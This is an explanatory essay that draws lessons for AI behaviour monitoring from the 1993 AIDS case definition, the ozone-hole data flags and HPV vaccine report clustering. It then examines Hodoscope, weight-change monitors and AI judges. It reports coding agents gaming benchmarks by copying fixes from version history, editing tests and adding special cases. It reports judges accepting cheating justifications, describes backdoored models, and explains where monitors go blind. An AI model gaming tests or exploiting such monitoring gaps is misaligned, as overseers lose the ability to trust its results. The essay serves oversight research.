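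Sandra's CD4 count had been between 200 and 300, and pelvic inflammatory disease was not among the conditions added, so on those facts she would not have met the wider definition either.

### Where the extra cases came from

Reported cases among adults and adolescents rose from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, an increase of 111%. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* shows how people qualified in 1993:

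| Criterion | Cases |
|---|---|
| A condition on the old list | 48,068 |
| Low CD4 count only | 50,061 |
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 3,988 |
| Recurrent pneumonia | 1,251 |
| Invasive cervical cancer | 151 |

Nineteen people had more than one of the added illnesses, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total. Cases under the old definition fell by 2%, so the new criteria account for the whole increase. Low CD4 counts alone accounted for about 90% of the added cases. The three illnesses accounted for about 10%, with cervical cancer making up only 0.3% of the added cases.

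The added illnesses mattered more for the groups the critics had been worried about. Women made up 26% of the people who qualified through one of them, compared with 16% of all cases in 1993. Black people made up 63%, compared with 36%. The overall increase also varied between groups:

| Group | 1992 | 1993 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42,445 | 86,986 | 105% |
| Women | 6,571 | 16,514 | 151% |
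| White | 23,305 | 47,003 | 102% |
| Black | 16,582 | 36,951 | 123% |
| Hispanic | 8,541 | 18,318 | 114% |
| Gay and bisexual men with no history of injecting drugs | 25,864 | 48,266 | 87% |
| Women and heterosexual men who had injected drugs | 12,163 | 28,687 | 136% |
| People with haemophilia | 360 | 1,041 | 189% |

The larger increase among women does not by itself prove that the old definition had undercounted them, because women's cases were also rising under the old definition, by 10% to 7,242, while men's fell by 4%. Women's share of cases was 13.4% in 1992. In 1993 it was 15.1% among cases that met the old definition and 16.0% among all cases, so about two-thirds of the increase in women's share appeared without the new criteria. This split is rough because a doctor who reported someone for a low CD4 count might not have reported a listed illness as well.

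The largest increase was among people with haemophilia, though hardly any of them were newly infected after 1985. CDC suggests their numbers rose because doctors were already testing their blood regularly. A low CD4 count qualifies a person only if someone measures it, and OTA had warned that poorer women and drug users might have less access to the test, which typically cost patients $150. The new criterion may therefore still have undercounted some of the people whose exclusion had prompted the change.

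### Why the rise was partly a one-off

When an agency starts counting a condition that can last for years, its first count includes everyone who already has it. Suppose 3,000 people already have the condition and 1,000 more develop it each year. If doctors report everyone promptly, the agency will record 4,000 cases in the first year and 1,000 in the second, although nothing about the condition has changed.

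Something similar happened in 1993, when 56% of reported cases were ones doctors had diagnosed in earlier years, compared with 42% in 1992. Total reports rose 111% from 1992 to 1993, but cases diagnosed and reported in the same year rose 60%, from about 28,400 to 45,500. Reports peaked at 33,875 in the first quarter of 1993 and fell to 18,957 in the last. Castro and colleagues had predicted this pattern before the change, though they expected an increase of about 75%.

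Even the 60% probably overstates the lasting effect. People who qualified through the new criteria were generally at an earlier stage of the disease, with a median CD4 count of 121, compared with 44 for the others. Someone included in 1993 because of a low CD4 count might otherwise have entered the statistics in 1995, after developing a listed illness. The new definition also included people who would have died without ever meeting the old one, and the yearly totals don't show how many people were in each group.

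The CDC had also known these people existed. In 1992 Castro and colleagues estimated that 120,000–190,000 infected Americans had low CD4 counts but none of the listed illnesses. A group can therefore be missing from official counts even when the agency doing the counting knows about it.

Credit for the change is hard to divide. The National Library of Medicine's *Action on AIDS* attributes it to protests by the activist group ACT UP. Activists did ask for the three added illnesses, but the CDC itself proposed the criterion that produced most of the new cases. One of its reasons was that better treatment was delaying the listed illnesses, making the old definition less useful. The CDC made its proposal a year after the lawsuit, and outside pressure may have made it act sooner.

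The new category also made some information harder to collect. Before 1993, a report had to include a listed illness. Afterwards, most cases qualified through a CD4 count, and the reporting system did not consistently record the illnesses that followed. The CDC came to rely on a separate study of medical records to track those illnesses (McNaghten, Wolfe and colleagues, 2007, *Improving the Representativeness of Behavioral and Clinical Surveillance for Persons with HIV*). An AI developer could have the same problem if it replaced written descriptions of what a model did with a quick automatic flag.

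### Did software throw away the ozone hole?

When a NASA satellite recorded very low ozone readings over Antarctica, its software marked them as doubtful but kept them. NASA scientists were examining the readings in 1984, before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole from the ground. A popular story, which is only partly right, says the satellite recorded the hole for years but its software deleted the readings because they were too low to be believed.

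The IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) prints a letter from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters blames the story on a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the data at the time and gave a wrong answer in a television interview.

Scientists measure the ozone above a place in Dobson units. One unit is the amount that would form a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. The satellite measured ultraviolet light, and the software needed a typical pattern of ozone at different heights to convert those measurements into a total. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software had 21 such patterns, with totals from 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range. According to McPeters's letter,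 it therefore flagged anything below 180.

The check was reasonable, since a satellite making 50 million measurements a year was bound to produce some bad ones. But the check tested each reading separately, so ozone could have fallen gradually from 300 units to 190 without triggering a flag. McPeters writes that ozone in the hole first fell below the threshold in October 1983, so the flags could not have revealed the hole's earlier development.

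There may have been an earlier clue. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls plotting, in 1978, where software had failed to process an older satellite's readings from 1970–71. The plot showed most of the failures over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed it for most of an hour without agreeing on what it meant. This is one person's memory decades later, but it suggests that where readings were rejected can be informative even when nobody trusts their values.

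### A wrong comparison

NASA was processing the data about nine months late, so the team did not see the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. The number of flags had risen suddenly. The scientists first suspected the satellite, which was well past its planned lifetime, and compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units, while the satellite's were below 180.

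The station was wrong, because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. But it had a good record, and its readings looked normal. Suppose the team had thought there was a 20% chance that the low ozone was real, and that the station gave the right answer 95% of the time. A normal reading from the station would reduce that chance to about 1%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.013

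These probabilities are invented, but they show how a careful team could become less confident in a correct result. The real team kept investigating. New South Pole data in October 1984 matched the satellite measurements, and Bhartia and McPeters say the team submitted a summary to a conference that December.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985. Their evidence came from a ground instrument at Halley Bay that had a long record and did not depend on NASA's software. Shanklin recalls, in a comment below *What did NASA know?* by the climate scientist Gavin (2017), that he plotted the lowest ozone values for each spring and that this convinced Farman something was happening. The plot showed a decline over many years, whereas a single low reading might have been a fault or an unusual year.

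Halley Bay's readings would have been a better check than the South Pole's, but they were not in the archive that NASA used. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values. The centre worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there contacted the satellite team. Gavin concludes that poor communication between groups delayed the discovery more than excessive faith in software did.

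Farman, Bhartia and McPeters agree that NASA kept the readings, but their accounts differ on whether anyone was looking at them. In an interview quoted in another comment on that article, Farman recalled that NASA had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. Bhartia and McPeters maintain that the team found the problem within hours. They have a reputation to defend, and Farman was describing another organisation's work from outside.

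To use the flagged readings, the NASA team had to extend its set of patterns by extrapolating from those for 200 and 250 units. For example, the team could make a 150-unit pattern by subtracting the difference between those two patterns from the 200-unit one at every height. Balloon measurements later showed that the extrapolated patterns had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, though the resulting maps were close to the corrected versions. A rough new category was enough to show the hole, but the team needed direct measurements to describe it accurately.

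### One illness under several names

The third case involves vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer. In 2013, three countries raised concerns about conditions reported after vaccination. Japan reported complex regional pain syndrome, which causes lasting pain, usually in a limb. Denmark reported postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up. The Netherlands reported long-lasting fatigue.

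Safety agencies usually look for a problem by counting how often reports mention a particular term. This can fail when people describe the same illness differently. Suppose 100 girls have the same condition, but six are reported as having POTS, five as having chronic fatigue syndrome and four as having complex regional pain syndrome, while the reports for the other 85 list only symptoms. Counting diagnoses would find three small groups, while counting headaches would find most of the 85 along with thousands of girls whose headache lasted a day.

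Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, looked for combinations of terms instead. They used latent class analysis to group 39,953 reports from the World Health Organization's database, each with at least two terms. This method assumes the reports come from several hidden classes and estimates how common each class is and how likely its reports are to mention each term.

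In an invented example with two classes and three terms, class A is rare and class B is common:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reports | 2% | 98% |
| Mention fatigue | 90% | 10% |
| Mention dizziness | 80% | 20% |
| Mention pain at the injection site | 5% | 70% |

A report that mentions fatigue and dizziness but no pain has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 in class A and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 in class B. Allowing for the size of the classes, the chance that it belongs to A is

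(0.02 × 0.684) / (0.02 × 0.684 + 0.98 × 0.006) ≈ 0.70

A distinctive combination of terms can place a report in a small class, even though each term also occurs in the large one. Chandler and colleagues ran the analysis 100 times from random starting points and kept two reports together only if they had shared a class in at least 90 runs.

This produced 4,116 clusters, only 54 of which contained five or more reports. The four largest held 71% of the reports and described known reactions, such as a sore arm or fainting. Two clinicians reviewed the clusters and identified four smaller ones, with 694 reports in total, that resembled the conditions causing concern. The most common terms in these clusters were headache, dizziness, and fatigue or fainting. Only 15% of the reports named one of the suspected diagnoses, so a search for those names would have missed the rest.

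The clusters made up less than 2% of the reports, which shows that clustering can find a small group. But the clinicians already knew what they were looking for. Doctors and national agencies had first raised the concerns, and the analysis found more cases that might be relevant. The result is weaker evidence that clustering can reveal a problem nobody has suspected.

Chandler and colleagues also compared HPV vaccines with other vaccines given to females aged 9–25. They used the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of reports that mention the combination for one vaccine by the share for the others:

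(596 / 45,780) / (175 / 32,839) ≈ 2.44

The combination was more than twice as common in the HPV reports. This was still true when the researchers excluded Japan and Denmark, which suggests that the concerns in those two countries were not the only cause. However, the ratio compares reports rather than vaccinated people, so it would also rise if worried families and doctors were more likely to report fatigue after an HPV vaccine than after another one. Chandler and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether the vaccine caused the symptoms.

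Other evidence points against a causal link. The European Medicines Agency concluded in 2015 that the evidence did not support a causal link between the vaccine and POTS or complex regional pain syndrome. A nationwide study in Norway found no association between the vaccine and chronic fatigue syndrome. The symptoms are also common among teenagers. In a Danish survey, 30% of 13-year-old girls had headaches every week and 20% felt dizzy.

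### A cluster that recorded publicity

*A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports* (Ward, Thorsen and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kind of clustering to 963 serious reports from Denmark and found four clusters. In one cluster, 95% of the 130 reports arrived after the start of 2015, compared with 56–75% in the others. A Danish television documentary about girls who had become ill after vaccination aired in March 2015, and vaccination rates fell sharply.

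The cluster also accounted for most of a spike in December 2015, when the authorities received 64 reports in one week, shortly after the European Medicines Agency published its conclusions. Of the cluster's other reports, 93% also date from 2015 or later, so the spike doesn't explain the whole pattern. Ward and colleagues judged that publicity had probably prompted many of the reports.

They offer another explanation. In 2015 a US medical institute revised its criteria for chronic fatigue syndrome, making cognitive problems and disturbed sleep core symptoms and listing digestive and urinary problems as secondary ones. All of these were common in the cluster. Doctors may have started asking about the listed symptoms and recording them more often, in which case the cluster would partly reflect how the institute had redefined the syndrome.

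Both explanations rest on dates and symptoms, because the researchers could not read the patients' medical records. Symptoms reported because of publicity may still be real, since a documentary could lead someone to report an illness that had begun years earlier, whether or not the vaccine caused it. So the cluster is evidence of when and how people reported symptoms, but it can't show how many became ill or why.

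The amount of detail in each report also affected the clusters. Ward and colleagues found that this was one of the main differences between the groups, with a median of 42 terms per report in one cluster and five in another. Clusters of AI transcripts could be misleading in the same way. Long conversations give a model more to describe than short ones, and users may send more complaints about a behaviour after reading about it in the news. An overseer who sees a new cluster should check whether the behaviour became more common or was only reported more often.

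The Danish analysis could also have missed small groups. A model with m clusters and k terms needs at least mk + m − 1 reports, so the final model, with four clusters and 192 terms, needed 771. A fifth cluster would have raised this to 964, and the researchers had 963. They chose four clusters by a statistical criterion, not because of this limit, but they did have to leave out most of the rarer terms. They acknowledge that they may have missed small clusters defined by those terms.

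### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outside pressure worked in the AIDS case because the patients knew they were ill and that officials had refused them benefits. Users of an AI system can apply similar pressure when they can see that something has gone wrong, such as when an agent deletes their files. They are less likely to complain about an answer that is subtly wrong or flatters them. Someone who receives a reference from an invented employer may never find out that it is fake, and the person who requested it has no reason to complain.

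The AI counterpart of the instrument at Halley Bay is a second method that doesn't share the first one's blind spots, such as a probe used alongside a dictionary of features, or a taxonomy based on a different question. The second method can be wrong too, as the South Pole station's readings were, so a disagreement shows only that at least one of the two methods needs checking.

Reanalysis depends on what the original system kept. NASA had kept its flagged readings and could reprocess them, and Chandler and colleagues could regroup reports because the database had kept every symptom. The CDC could not recover illnesses that nobody had reported. A developer can sort transcripts again with a new question only if it has kept the transcripts themselves, rather than just cluster titles and counts.

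AI overseers may also have less time to notice a missing category. Nineteen months passed between Shanklin's letter and the British paper, and more than five years between the 1987 AIDS definition and its replacement. The ozone hole was still there when scientists recognised it, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has noticed what the taxonomy of its behaviour left out.

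All three cases, like the eating disorder and overdose records, are known because someone eventually found or suspected a gap. This also limits what they can show about AI monitoring. A history of gaps can't include those nobody found, so the methods that exposed the known ones can look more reliable than they are.

Suppose there are 100 missing categories. In 40 of them the people affected know that they have been harmed, and outside pressure exposes half. In the other 60 nobody knows, and researchers find only 5%:

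| | Missing categories | Found |
|---|---|---|
| People know they have been harmed | 40 | 20 |
| Nobody knows | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 23 |

Of the 100 cases, 77 would still be hidden, most of them in situations where nobody knew to complain. A historian would find only the other 23. Outside pressure would have exposed 20 of those (87%), so the historian might wrongly conclude that affected people usually reveal a missing category.

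The selection of cases also obscures how much time false alarms take up. Many flagged satellite readings really were errors, but people seldom recount checks that found nothing. If overseers investigated every odd cluster as thoroughly as NASA investigated the Antarctic readings, they might spend most of their time on faults and artefacts. The historical cases show that a classification can conceal something important and that people can sometimes recover it, but not how often either happens.

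## Can reviewers find behaviour that nobody has named?

Reviewers can find unnamed misbehaviour by comparing groups of AI agents and reading the actions that one group takes unusually often. Hodoscope, a tool that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026, works this way. They used it to discover that several models had been copying answers in a programming test. The tool is much less useful for behaviour that all the groups share or that happens only once.

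### An action that looked routine

The researchers wanted such a tool because AI judges can miss a kind of cheating they don't know about. In one example, an agent running on the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 was taking SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known faults in real software. The evaluation used an outdated version of the test, which still contained each project's later history, including the official fixes. The agent looked through a project's version history, and Claude, acting as the judge, described this as routine.

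Claude saw only the command that opened the history. Programmers run this command every day, so calling it routine would have been reasonable in ordinary work. Running it was cheating here only because the test was meant to measure whether an agent could work out a fix by itself.

The post announcing the tool, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), also reports that AI judges often accepted an agent's justification for cheating. The researchers therefore use language models only to help a person choose what to read.

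### From a log of actions to a map

Hodoscope starts with records from at least two groups, such as several models taking the same test or one model working under different conditions. (Clio's searches for unanticipated uses, by contrast, clustered a single body of traffic.) A language model reads each action and its result, then writes one line on what the agent did and another on why it probably did so. One example in the instructions is "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by "For inspecting surrounding logic".

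A second model converts each summary into an embedding, here a list of 3,072 numbers. t-SNE then places the actions on a flat map so that each tends to be near those it most resembles. The program calculates each group's density across the map by putting a small smooth hill on each of the group's actions and adding the hills together. The density is high where many of the group's actions lie close together. Every group's density has the same total, so a group doesn't stand out just because it has more actions.

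The last step compares the groups. At any point p on the map, the difference for group g is its own density minus the average density of the other groups:

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over the other groups h] / (K − 1)

Here f is a group's density and K is the number of groups. In an invented case with three agents, the share of each agent's actions that fall in a region can stand in for density:

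| Region of the map | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for code | 30% | 34% | 32% | −3 |
| Running tests | 20% | 18% | 22% | 0 |
| Reading the version history | 12% | 1% | 3% | +10 |
| Deleting a failing test | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Agent A spends most of its time searching and testing, but so do the others. On A's map, the region for reading the version history would be bright red, and a reviewer could click the points there to see the original actions.

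Hodoscope can also produce a reading list for each group. The list starts with the action where the difference is greatest. The program then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score, which is a weight based on the difference multiplied by the distance to the nearest action already chosen. Including the distance keeps the list from filling up with near copies.

### The flaw in Commit0

The discovery came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild software libraries that have had their core code removed. The full set has 54 libraries (*Commit0*, 2024). OpenHands, which compares models on this and other benchmarks, had given the agents each project with its full version history, so they could look up the missing code.

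Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and saw a cluster of version-history commands that was unusually dense for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. When they read examples, they found the agent searching the history for the original code and copying it. OpenHands then removed the old history and ran the test again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the results:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
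|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 seconds | 1,404 seconds |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 seconds | 2,947 seconds |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 seconds | 1,033 seconds |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 seconds | 2,921 seconds |

These percentages are probably based on very few tasks. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a short, 16-task version of the benchmark, and every score in the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth. If OpenHands used that version, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from eight tasks to three, and each of the other models' scores fell by two.

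A model can easily lose two tasks by chance on a retest. If two results changed and each was equally likely to get better or worse, both would get worse a quarter of the time. With five changed results, the chance that all would get worse is one in 32. The scores alone are therefore fairly good evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 and weak evidence against any one of the others.

The records of what MiniMax-M2.5 did are much stronger evidence. About 17% of its 940 actions exploited the version history, and it took almost four times as long once it had to write the code itself. Neubig blames the test's set-up and notes that the model does well on other benchmarks. The researchers write in their post that Claude Opus also copied from the history, but it isn't among the five models with published before-and-after scores.

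### How much reading it saves

Hodoscope also led the researchers to two already known kinds of cheating. One was iQuest's use of the version history. The other was on ImpossibleBench, whose programming tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable ones. Separate clusters showed GPT-5 changing the tests, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden information to get past the checks.

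Each of the three investigations took at most ten minutes and required reading at most 12 actions. The researchers call the two rediscoveries blind tests, but the reviewers were Hodoscope's own designers, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench. Someone new to the tool might be slower to recognise what a cluster meant.

To measure the saving without relying on a reviewer, Zhong and colleagues wrote rules that identify clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file, and recorded how far down a group's reading list the first such action appeared. They repeated this ten times, each with a random half of the actions. The table gives the average position, along with results for versions of the tool missing one part.

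| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that match the rule | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

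Hodoscope reached a confirmed case 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. In each test, a reviewer would by then have read less than a twentieth as much text as an average run contains.

The random results are close to the expected values. If m of N actions are misbehaviour, a reader going through them in random order will reach the first at position (N + 1)/(m + 1) on average, which gives 5.7, 88.5 and 30.1 for the three tests. Random reading would therefore have found a common behaviour, like the copying on Commit0, almost as quickly, provided that the reader recognised it.

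The rules record when a misbehaving action appears on the list, but it is harder to measure whether a reviewer would recognise it. A person might read the action and see nothing wrong, as Claude did. A reviewer has little reason to be suspicious of one version-history command found at random, but more reason to ask why one model issued dozens of them and the others few. Hodoscope's advantage could therefore be larger than the table suggests, but nobody has tested this with independent reviewers.

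The measurement also starts from the right group, since the researchers used only MiniMax-M2.5's reading list for Commit0. An overseer with 15 models would have 15 lists, and the first four actions on each would add up to 60, which is still a manageable number to read.

### Which parts of the tool matter

Hodoscope's central idea is to compare groups, but removing the comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, a list that favoured the densest parts of the group's own map did almost as well. Commands that read the version history resemble one another, so they probably form a dense cluster with or without a comparison. The evidence that comparison speeds up discovery therefore comes mainly from one test, where results varied a lot between repetitions.

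Summaries mattered most for iQuest. Without them, the first case dropped from third place to 31st, probably because the raw text of the actions was grouped by project vocabulary. Weaker models from 2024 produced summaries and embeddings that worked about as well as those from newer models. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since processing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest test cost about $35.

HDBSCAN finds dense clusters and can leave isolated points out. The researchers used it to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. Although they used the correct answers to choose the best minimum cluster size for each test, this method did worse than Hodoscope every time, and on iQuest it took three times as long as random reading. An action that fits no cluster may be part of a pattern specific to the target group or may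 be a harmless oddity, and this ranking can't separate the two.

### Choices that come before the map

Hodoscope doesn't need a list of misbehaviours, but someone still has to decide which actions count as similar. The researchers made that decision in their instructions for the summaries. They adjusted the wording, using 19 hand-picked examples of ordinary programming, until similar actions received similar embeddings. They told the model to leave out file, library and function names, and the content of any output.

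Leaving details out of summaries lets a search in one project match a search in another, but it can also remove the detail that makes an action harmful. Suppose an agent that should be sorting holiday photos opens a file of saved passwords. The action's summary might be "Read lines from a file", the same as if the agent had opened a list of photo names. Even if one agent opened password files a hundred times as often as the others, its map might show nothing unusual. A reviewer can open the original action, but would have no reason to choose that one.

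*AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of such choices in a different tool. In three failed attempts to set up a password-protected web service, agents spent 105 operations on login problems. Sorting by the literal type of action put 102 of these under "run", together with 97 unrelated operations. Sorting by a broader kind of action scattered the login operations across six groups, including editing and version control. Only sorting by task brought them together, under "diagnose authentication", and showed that they had used 46% of the agents' tokens.

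The level of detail in the categories can also determine whether two groups look different. *TraceML* (2026) compared how people and AI agents develop machine-learning systems. With broad categories of action, the agent Codex was about as similar to the best human competitors as groups of people were to one another. With narrower categories, Codex clearly differed from those competitors.

The analyst also chooses the comparison groups. MiniMax-M2.1 may have copied from the version history too, so comparing MiniMax-M2.5 with it alone might have produced a weaker signal. A developer that compares a new model with the previous one will see what changed but will have trouble seeing any fault the two share. Comparing one customer's agents with another's would suit a different problem, such as an agent that cuts corners only on certain kinds of work.

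### Shared behaviour and single events

In the invented table, all three agents delete failing tests in 5% of their actions. The difference is zero for each agent, so the map doesn't show this shared problem. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that misbehaviour usually varies between models and tests, as it did in their three cases. However, models with similar training could learn the same bad habit. A shared habit might still appear on a reading list based on density alone, if the actions form a dense enough cluster.

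A single event is harder to find than a cluster of similar ones. The cluster that the researchers noticed contained 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions, or 2%, while a single action contributes 0.025% of the group's density. The researchers concede that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

A t-SNE map can make unnamed behaviour even harder to find because it can hide outliers. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the rest, however far away it was in the original data. The method assigns every point some neighbours and pulls them together on the map, even when the nearest neighbour is very distant in the data. In a test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, the t-SNE map mixed the frauds with the ordinary records. Principal component analysis, which keeps the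 directions in which the data vary most, left them mostly separate.

Bergam and colleagues also prove that data with barely separated groups can produce exactly the same map as data with well-separated ones. The actions in a striking cluster are therefore worth reading, but the cluster doesn't show that they are a distinct kind of behaviour. The Hodoscope team tried principal component analysis and several other methods, and preferred t-SNE because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. An overseer worried about isolated incidents might choose a different method.

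### Looking for changes in the weights

Another approach examines a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, instead of its transcripts. Fine-tuning a model means training it further, which changes its weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare the weights before and after fine-tuning and look for the largest changes.

Take a layer whose weights form a table W, and let ΔW be the table after fine-tuning minus the table before it. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple parts:

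ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction in which the layer now changes its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the change. The researchers keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two tables in every layer. They measure how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary conversations, and record the highest and lowest values. They flag a later conversation if its alignment with any direction falls outside that direction's recorded range.

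False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. Among n ordinary conversations, the latest has a 1/n chance of scoring highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of scoring lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations, that limit is 2%, as long as ordinary use doesn't change.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which drop their safety rules when a secret phrase appears. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the answers that followed the phrase, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers suspected that the secret phrases, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained the model with rarer phrases, the rate for completed answers rose only to 70%,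 so the phrases' frequency can't be the whole explanation.

Because the monitor checks each conversation separately, it can flag an event the first time it happens, whereas Hodoscope would need a cluster of similar events. But the monitor checks for the effects of fine-tuning, so it may miss a fault that the original model already had. It also usually needs the original model's weights. In tests without them, the results ranged from perfect detection to little better than chance.

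They also used the method to look for behaviour without knowing what they would find. They ran a million conversations through each of three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe the most extreme conversations for every direction. The descriptions suggested, among other things, that a Qwen model had directions related to emoji. A follow-up test supported this, since Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. The researchers knew of no earlier report of this habit, which is harmless but shows that the method can expose behaviour nobody had named.

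This search depends on the conversations too. If none of the million contains a backdoor's secret phrase, the extreme examples can't show what the phrase does. The labels also lose information. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the training data for one model, OLMo, but none of its labels mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but their ten-word limit on labels may be another reason. For one direction in a Llama model, a longer description mentioned Chinese political texts in two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme. The ten-word version mentioned only that sentences broke off in the middle.

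*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) applies a related method to answers that may exploit a faulty test. The method records how training on each answer would change the model, then uses k-means to sort the answers into two groups. An expert reads samples and decides which group contains the cheating. Using only two groups assumes that cheating is the main difference between the answers.

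Success on backdoors may not carry over to subtler behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers had tested the weight-based monitor on individual inputs but never compared it with methods that look for changes in activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing contests in which some teams worked for tens of hours without finding a model's hidden behaviour. It also cites an argument that models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect.

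### What each method could reveal

No published study appears to have tested Hodoscope and the weight-based method on the same system, so the table's entries are inferred from how the methods work. The table also includes random reading of whole runs for comparison.

| Unnamed behaviour | Hodoscope | Weight changes | Random reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent in one group, rare in the others | Likely | Only if fine-tuning produced it | Likely |
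| Equally frequent in every group | Only if it forms a dense cluster | Only if fine-tuning produced it | Likely |
| Happens once | Unlikely | Possible, if fine-tuning produced it | Very unlikely |
| Differs from normal actions only in a detail that the summary omits | Unlikely | Possible, if fine-tuning produced it | Possible, if frequent |
| Harmful only as a sequence of steps | Unlikely | Uncertain | Possible, if frequent |
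| Has not yet occurred | No | Not until it occurs | No |

Random reading does better than its position in the earlier table suggests, because no summary, map or choice of groups can hide a behaviour from the reader. Someone who reads a whole run can also connect its steps. An agent might read a customer's records as part of its job, then post them on a public page an hour later. Hodoscope summarises each action separately, so both actions could look ordinary on its map. A random sample also lets reviewers estimate how common a behaviour is, which they can't do from a list of actions chosen for being unusual.

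The drawback is that rare behaviour takes a long time to find. If 30 of 10,000 conversations contained an invented job reference, a reader would go through about 320 conversations on average to reach the first. Hodoscope might not help, because its summaries, like Clio's, could make genuine and invented references look the same.

An overseer with time to read 100 actions could take 60 from Hodoscope's lists and choose 40 at random. If every agent deleted failing tests in 5% of its actions, the random sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one deletion, even though the agents would not differ in how often they did this.

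## What happens when a discovered category guides the next round of monitoring?

Once reviewers have named a behaviour, a developer can describe it to an AI judge and count how often it occurs. The count then influences what reviewers read next. This creates path dependence, because what overseers happen to find first can shape what they find for a long time afterwards.

Suppose reviewers discover that coding agents copy finished fixes from a project's history. The developer adds a description of this to the judge's instructions, and the next month the judge flags 300 runs. Copying is now the largest item on the dashboard, so the developer assigns more reviewers to it. They find new variants, and the developer adds those to the instructions too. The agents may also be falsifying their progress reports, but if nobody has described that behaviour to the judge, its count is zero and nobody has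 a reason to look for it.

No published study appears to have followed this whole loop inside an AI company. Researchers have tested parts of it, including what happens when a judge's instructions list behaviours that reviewers have already found.

### Adding examples to a judge's prompt

Zhong and colleagues ran this test on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating. They picked six examples in under ten minutes from the clusters Hodoscope showed them. Two showed an agent editing a test, and four showed it adding special cases or hidden state to the source code so that a test would pass. The researchers added comments on why such actions counted as cheating.

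The original prompt already instructed the judge to look for cheating, to distrust the agent's justifications and to treat any change to the tests as cheating. It also included instructions for scoring each run for suspicion from 0 to 1. The new prompt kept all of this and added the six examples, with two notes that they were not exhaustive.

The researchers used two measures, AUC and the detection rate at 5% false alarms. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for probes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every cheating run scores higher than every honest one. The detection rate is the share of cheating runs that the judge catches when its threshold is set to flag no more than 5% of honest runs.

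| Judge | AUC, original prompt | AUC, with examples | Detection rate, original prompt | Detection rate, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
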